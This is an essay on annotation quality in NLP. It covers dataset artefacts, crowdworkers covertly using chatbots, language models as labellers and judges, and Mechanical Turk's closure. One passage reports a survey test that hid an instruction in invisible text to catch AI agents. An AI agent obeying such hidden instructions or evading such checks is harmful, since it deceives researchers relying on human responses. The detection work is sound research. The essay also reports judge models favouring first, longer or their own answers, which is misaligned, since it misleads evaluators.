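Evidence is mixed on whether adversarial examples make better training data. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of the SNLI and MNLI training data with an equal number of their own adversarial examples, RoBERTa did much better on the adversarial tests and about as well as before on SNLI and MNLI. Bowman and colleagues found in 2020 that 8,500 pairs from the Adversarial NLI collection prepared a model for other tasks slightly less well than 8,500 from MNLI. But this is a weak test of the method, because they sampled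 from a combined collection that also included SNLI and MNLI, so only about 15% of the pairs would have been adversarial.

### Shortcuts in newer datasets

SNLI's artefacts are still in the data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that the phrase "nobody is" marks a contradiction every time it appears. Phrases such as "a human" point to entailment, and "waiting for" and "is winning" point to neutral. The paper proposes adding altered examples written by a language model and balancing the sampling of the training data.

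Replacing human writers with language models can make artefacts worse. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three models the instructions SNLI's workers received. A classifier given only the hypotheses scored 86% to 96% on the models' sentences, compared with 72% on SNLI. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's roughly 134,000 training pairs, mostly in contradictions. The models' sentences also contained gender stereotypes like those in SNLI.

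The three models (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) are now old, and the researchers used only one prompt. They also sent each caption separately, so a model had no access to its earlier sentences and could not use them to avoid repetition. Newer models with better prompts might write more varied sentences.

### Checking text that has no correct version

Proebsting and Poliak also checked 300 labels from each source by hand. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's, so GPT-4's sentences did at least as well on the usual quality check, even though their labels were much easier to guess. Checking examples one at a time will not find an artefact, because it is a fault in the collection as a whole and doesn't make any single example wrong.

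Majority voting can't solve this problem, because a writing task has no single correct answer. "There are animals outdoors" and "Two dogs are outside" are equally good responses to the same request. Agreement is reassuring when annotators are tagging a noun, but when several writers produce the same sentence, the researcher pays for duplicates that make the dataset more predictable.

Votes are still useful for checking whether a sentence fits its intended label, especially when writers have a reason to break the rules. In the last two rounds of Adversarial NLI, about half of the sentences that the model appeared to misclassify failed verification. A worker who is paid to make a model fail can write a sentence whose label is doubtful, in which case the model may have been right.

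Other checks have to cover many sentences at once. Poliak and colleagues recommend that every new inference dataset be reported with the score of a classifier that is not shown the premises. Geva and colleagues recommend testing models during collection on sentences by writers who are not in the training data, while researchers can still recruit more people or limit how much each one writes. Finding stereotypes requires a separate review of how the sentences describe people, because a sentence that contains a stereotype may still be labelled correctly.

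Preventing artefacts during writing is also easier than removing them later. Gururangan and colleagues suggest using a program to flag sentences that rely on overused tricks, so that the writer can try something else. They point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in entailed and neutral sentences, where it would become a new clue to the label. Deleting all the easy examples would also remove useful ones, such as those that teach a model that a dog is an animal.

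## Language models in place of crowdworkers

Proebsting and Poliak replaced SNLI's writers with language models. Crowdworkers can also use a language model without telling the researcher, by pasting a task's instructions into a chatbot and submitting its answer as their own.

### Summaries that workers may not have written

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, looked for language model use among Mechanical Turk workers about six months after ChatGPT came out. They reused a task from a 2019 study of how information gets lost as people pass it on. For $1, workers read the abstract of a medical paper and summarised it in about 100 words. Forty-four workers produced 46 different summaries.

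General-purpose detectors did badly on this kind of text. GPTZero, for example, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT, so they trained their own classifier on human summaries from 2019 and 320 summaries by ChatGPT. It was 99% accurate on test summaries from the same two sources. The classifier then estimated the probability that ChatGPT had written each of the 46 new summaries. The probability was above 50% for 21 of them (46%) and above 98% for 15 (33%).

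The range of 33% to 46% comes from using two cut-offs and does not include the uncertainty from having so few summaries. The 95% confidence interval is 20% to 45% for the strict cut-off and 31% to 61% for the loose one.

The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which the classifier did not use. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. This is a weak check, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one in five human summaries would pass it 33% of the time. Better evidence comes from the thirteen summaries that contained pasted text but had little wording in common with the abstract. The classifier attributed ten of these to ChatGPT.

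Nobody knows who wrote the 46 summaries. The 99% accuracy applies to unedited ChatGPT output, not to workers' own drafts polished by a chatbot. Summarising a medical abstract is also hard for a person and easy for a chatbot, so the result is weak evidence of how often workers use chatbots to label nouns.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Later studies mostly concern surveys. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked 250 people about drones and privacy. They flagged respondents who copied a question and pasted in outside text, who pasted at least once per written answer, or who admitted using a model. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes a similar check on 928 people, which compared the length of each answer with the number of keys pressed.

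In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents that complete a whole survey without a person. One of their tests hid an instruction in transparent text, which software can read but people can't see.

| Study | Data collected | Platform | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | 33–46% |
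| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | 84% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Prolific | 8% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | May–July 2025 | Prolific | About 9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Published October 2026 | Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Published October 2026 | Prolific | 6% |

The platform mattered a lot. Xu and Malkin had only about 50 people in each group, but a gap between 8% and 84% is far too large to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues' tests flagged 2.4% of people who took the survey in person, so some of the 6% on Prolific were probably false alarms. Some of the 41% may have been people who pasted text, not agents.

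Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that flagged about 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and under 1% of those from twelve other companies. The researchers suspected old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots, because the flagged answers were very poor and chatbots outperformed people on nearly all the study's measures.

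More people on Prolific say they have ever used a model than these checks catch in any one survey. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants reported using one to help with written survey answers.

### Requests, obstacles and detectors

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the summarising task on Prolific in July 2023 and estimated that about a third of workers used a language model. The study then tested several deterrents on 720 more people. Asking for a summary "in your own words" made little difference. Explicitly asking workers not to use a model, and also either blocking pasting or showing the abstract as an image, cut the estimated share who used one from 27.6% to about 16%.

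Blocking pasting also removes the best evidence of cheating. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of respondents still appeared to use a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed a sentence. The survey also received no keystroke data from 13.7% of respondents, perhaps because they had altered the page's code.

Prolific sells its own detector of language model use. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, reports that 98.7% of the participants the detector flagged had used a model, and that it wrongly flagged 0.6% of honest participants. The 98.7% depends on how many participants use a model. If 80 of 1,000 did and the detector caught them all, it would also flag about six of the other 920, so only about 94% of its flags would be right.

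Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in NLP, for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed that some came from language models. More than half of the 44 excluded those answers, but six kept at least some without marking them. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in the survey.

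Whether a model's answer does harm depends on what the researcher wanted. In the Prolific experiment, summaries that the classifier attributed to a model kept 40% of the abstract's key terms, compared with 31% for those it labelled human, and were more like one another. Someone who needs good summaries might prefer them, but they would have ruined the 2019 study, which set out to learn what people leave out.

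### ChatGPT and a codebook

Researchers can also use models openly to label texts. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers the same instructions for classifying tweets and news articles. The tasks included deciding whether a text was about content moderation, what its topic was, and whether it presented moderation as a problem or a solution. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average. Each ChatGPT label cost about a third of a cent, roughly a thirtieth of the price of a worker's label.

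Trained political science students had produced the reference labels using the same codebook. Accuracy was the share of labels that matched theirs, counting only texts where two students had chosen the same label. The students agreed about 79% of the time, so roughly a fifth of the texts were excluded, probably including many of the hardest.

This is a reasonable test of prescriptive annotation, where the aim is to apply someone else's rules. It would be a poor test of opinions, because if the students had reported whether each tweet offended them, a high score would only have shown that ChatGPT's labels matched two students' reactions.

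Even with a codebook, ChatGPT was right only 59% of the time when it judged whether tweets from 2023 were about content moderation. It misclassified tweets about the suspension of particular users, which Gilardi and colleagues blamed on a lack of examples in the instructions. The comparison favoured ChatGPT in one respect, because each text had labels from only two workers, so a majority vote could not remove individual mistakes as it had in the 2008 experiments. A vote of five workers might have closed part of the gap, but it would have cost more.

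ChatGPT's labels were also more consistent than the crowdworkers'. Two runs gave the same label 91% of the time on the default setting and 97% on a less random one, while pairs of workers agreed 56% of the time. But running a model twice is more like asking one person twice than asking two people. If the model misapplies a rule, it will probably make the same mistake on every run, and a vote among the runs will not correct it.

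### Training data written by a model

A model can write texts in addition to labelling them. For instance, a researcher can ask for a positive film review and use it as a training example labelled "positive". *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether training on such texts works less well for subjective tasks.

Li and colleagues first had 54 crowdworkers compare ten tasks in pairs and choose the more objective one, whose labels depended on clear features of the text rather than personal interpretation. They combined these choices into a ranking. GPT-3.5 then wrote 3,000 texts for each label, either from a description alone or after seeing a few real examples. The researchers trained BERT on equal amounts of real and synthetic text and tested it on real text. The table starts with the most objective task, and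 the last six tasks formed the most subjective group.

| Task | Accuracy with real data | Synthetic, no examples | Synthetic, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 95.3% | 89.3% | 91.6% |
| Relation between two things | 98.6% | 92.7% | 96.4% |
| Film review sentiment | 87.6% | 81.5% | 81.2% |
| Spam in text messages | 98.8% | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| Emotion on Reddit | 94.6% | 74.4% | 82.0% |
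| Irony in tweets | 73.9% | 63.6% | 81.9% |
| Emotion in tweets | 81.1% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 90.3% | 51.2% | 64.8% |
| Sentiment in financial news | 84.6% | 60.7% | 74.2% |
| Humour | 97.0% | 61.7% | 87.0% |

When GPT-3.5 was given no examples, its synthetic data lowered accuracy by an average of 5 points on the four more objective tasks and 24 points on the other six. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 could not produce the full variety of real jokes or sarcasm, and found that its texts were less varied than real ones.

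Subjectivity may not explain the whole drop. When the researchers had new crowdworkers label the sarcasm and humour texts, the workers agreed barely more than expected by chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.01 and 0.06). Yet BERT reached 90% and 97% on these tasks with real training data, which would be unlikely if the test labels recorded varying personal reactions. The sarcasm dataset labels headlines by publisher, counting those from the satirical site The Onion as sarcastic and those from HuffPost as not sarcastic. BERT could learn each site's style from real headlines, but nothing would have led GPT-3.5 to imitate either site.

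The results with examples support this explanation. Showing GPT-3.5 a few real texts reduced the average loss on the six subjective tasks from 24 points to 10, although the tasks were just as subjective as before. On irony, the synthetic data beat the real data. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about current models. A better model would not solve the problem that the labels record a text's source instead of a reader's judgment.

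### Whose opinions the labels match

In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) tested newer models on the POPQUORN ratings of politeness and offensiveness. They wanted to estimate the average rating for each age group, not a single correct label per text. In their main results, GPT-5.2's estimates were worst for people aged 50 and over. Telling the model to answer as a person with a particular background did not solve the problem, and on offensiveness this gave the largest error for the oldest group.

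A small number of human ratings did help. The researchers used prediction-powered inference, a method that measures a model's average error on a sample and subtracts it:

corrected estimate = average model label on all texts + average of (human label − model label) on the sample

Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 posts as offensive. People label a random sample of 200 from the full 10,000 and mark 42% as offensive, while the model marks 32% of the same 200. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 posts is 30% + (42% − 32%) = 40%.

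The corrected estimate can be more precise than the 42% from the human labels alone. If the model and the people differ on 18% of the sample, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 3.0 percentage points with the correction and 3.5 without it. Without the model, the researcher would need about 280 human labels to reach 3.0 points. If the model's labels were unrelated to people's, this simple correction would make the estimate less precise than one from the 200 human labels alone. More advanced versions therefore give a poor model less weight.

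Mehrotra and colleagues also tried collecting more human ratings from groups the model represented badly. They started with a random sample, trained a program to predict the model's errors from people's demographics, and then collected more ratings where it predicted large errors. They gave each extra rating less weight to avoid distorting the result. The table shows the results for offensiveness.

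| Method | Average error across age groups | Error for ages 50 and over | Confidence intervals that contained the true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with a few examples | 14.2 | Over 24 | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 told to adopt a background | Over 19 | 28.4 | 13% |
| Corrected with a random human sample | 3.9 | 5.6 | 95% |
| Corrected with a targeted human sample | 6.0 | 5.2 | 95% |

The paper reports errors in percentage points although the ratings ran from 1 to 5, so the figures are most useful for comparing methods. Nearly all of the improvement came from having a human sample, whether or not it was targeted. Targeting the sample helped the oldest group slightly but made the average across groups worse. On politeness, targeting reduced the oldest group's error more clearly, from 13.6 to 11.2, but again made the average slightly worse.

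The correction works only if people chose the human labels themselves. If a third of the people in the example secretly copied the model's labels, the measured error would shrink from 10 points to about 6.7, and the estimate would be 36.7% instead of 40%. A researcher who relies on a small sample of human labels therefore needs to verify that people produced them more carefully than with a large sample.

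### Reproducing disagreement

Correcting an average doesn't show which posts divide people. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained models to give a label, an explanation and a confidence score that reflects how many people would agree. They used datasets on sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness, with about three to six annotators per text. Part of the training reward was:

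reward = 1 − average difference between the model's shares and the annotators' shares

If 60% of annotators call a post offensive and the model answers "offensive" with a confidence of 0.9, the share it implies for each label is off by 0.3 and the reward is 0.7. The same answer with a confidence of 0.6 earns the full reward of 1. Answering "not offensive" with a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.8, so the minority label can score higher on this part of the reward than the majority label given with too much confidence.

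Lu and colleagues report that the trained models matched human disagreement better without losing accuracy, and were less overconfident about posts on which annotators disagreed. But each text had so few annotators that the share choosing each label, which the models learned to match, was a rough estimate.

### Models as judges

In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, the most common goal among researchers with crowdsourcing experience was judging the output of models (58%). Language models now do much of this work too. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4's choices between two answers matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They also found that model judges tended to favour the answer shown first, longer answers and possibly their own.

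These biases are easier to test in a model than in a person, because a model can judge the same pair again without remembering it. A researcher can swap the order of the answers, or pad one with repetition, and count how often the verdict changes. Using a judge from a different developer than the model being evaluated reduces the risk that the judge favours its own style.

High agreement with people is harder to interpret. Suppose 60% of readers prefer the friendlier of two answers on every pair, and 40% prefer the more concise one:

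| Judge | Agrees with a randomly chosen reader | Verdicts for the friendlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Another reader | 52% | 60% |
| A model that always picks the friendlier answer | 60% | 100% |
| A model that picks it at random 60% of the time | 52% | 60% |

The model that always picks the friendlier answer agrees with readers more often than they agree with one another, but its choices don't reflect the preferences of 40% of them. To detect this, a researcher needs several people's choices on each pair and should compare the share who chose each answer with the share the model predicts, separately for different groups where possible. If the criterion is factual accuracy, the model should be tested against errors marked by experts rather than popular choices, because people also miss errors in confident answers.

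A judge model's biases can also enter another model's training. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o draft reference explanations, which people checked, and then used GPT-4o-mini to score how well new explanations matched them. If GPT-4o-mini scored GPT-4o's phrasing higher than equally good alternatives, the model being trained would learn that phrasing.

### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers at the end of July 2026 and closed the platform permanently on 30 September. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reports that Amazon gave no specific reason. The closing notice, reproduced in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), mentions only "an assessment".

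Both articles connect the closure with AI and cite the estimate that up to 46% of workers used it for their tasks, although that figure comes from 46 summaries. AI may have contributed, but Krista Pawloski, a worker and organiser with the advocacy group Turkopticon, told CNBC that the platform had been declining for years as Amazon invested less and rivals appeared. Researchers had also been moving to Prolific and CloudResearch for their better quality controls, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

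The closure also ended access to these workers through two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, according to Amazon. Researchers can repeat their Mechanical Turk experiments only with a different pool of workers. If the results differ, they will find it hard to tell whether the original finding was wrong or the change of workers caused the difference.

Paid human data work continues elsewhere. Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific all recruit people to help train models, and many of the newer companies sell labels from experts or selected teams instead of work that anyone can do for a few cents. Experts are well suited to checking a medical answer or a legal argument, but they are a poor sample of the public when the question is what people find offensive.

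### What a replacement loses

When a language model replaces crowdworkers on objective labels, the main loss is the independence of their errors. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and each worker 80%. The model is more accurate than any one worker, but a majority vote of five workers with independent errors is right 94% of the time, while five runs of the model may repeat the same errors. Using several different models can make the errors more independent, though the models may share errors if they learned from similar texts.

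When annotators interpret a vague guideline differently, their disagreement reveals the problem. A model that replaces them may hide it by consistently applying one interpretation. Testing the guidelines on a few people first would still reveal most of these problems. A model can also find things that people miss. Velutharambath and colleagues used Qwen 3.5 to look for themes in 127 written answers, while two of them found 26 themes by hand. The model produced many near-duplicates, but also two themes they had missed.

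Replacing crowdworkers with a model loses more when the labels are opinions, because the researcher wants to measure people's own answers. A model can only predict what someone would say, and checking the prediction requires asking people. The same is true of evaluation when the criterion is enjoyment or taste. A well-tested model may lose little when the criterion can be checked, such as whether a summary gives the right date.

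When language models produce text in place of crowdworkers, the responses lose variety that nobody thought to ask for. Xu and Malkin's survey asked respondents whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people suspected of using a model, 16 named a scientist, such as Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other 153 did, and that group more often chose a relative, a friend or a performer.
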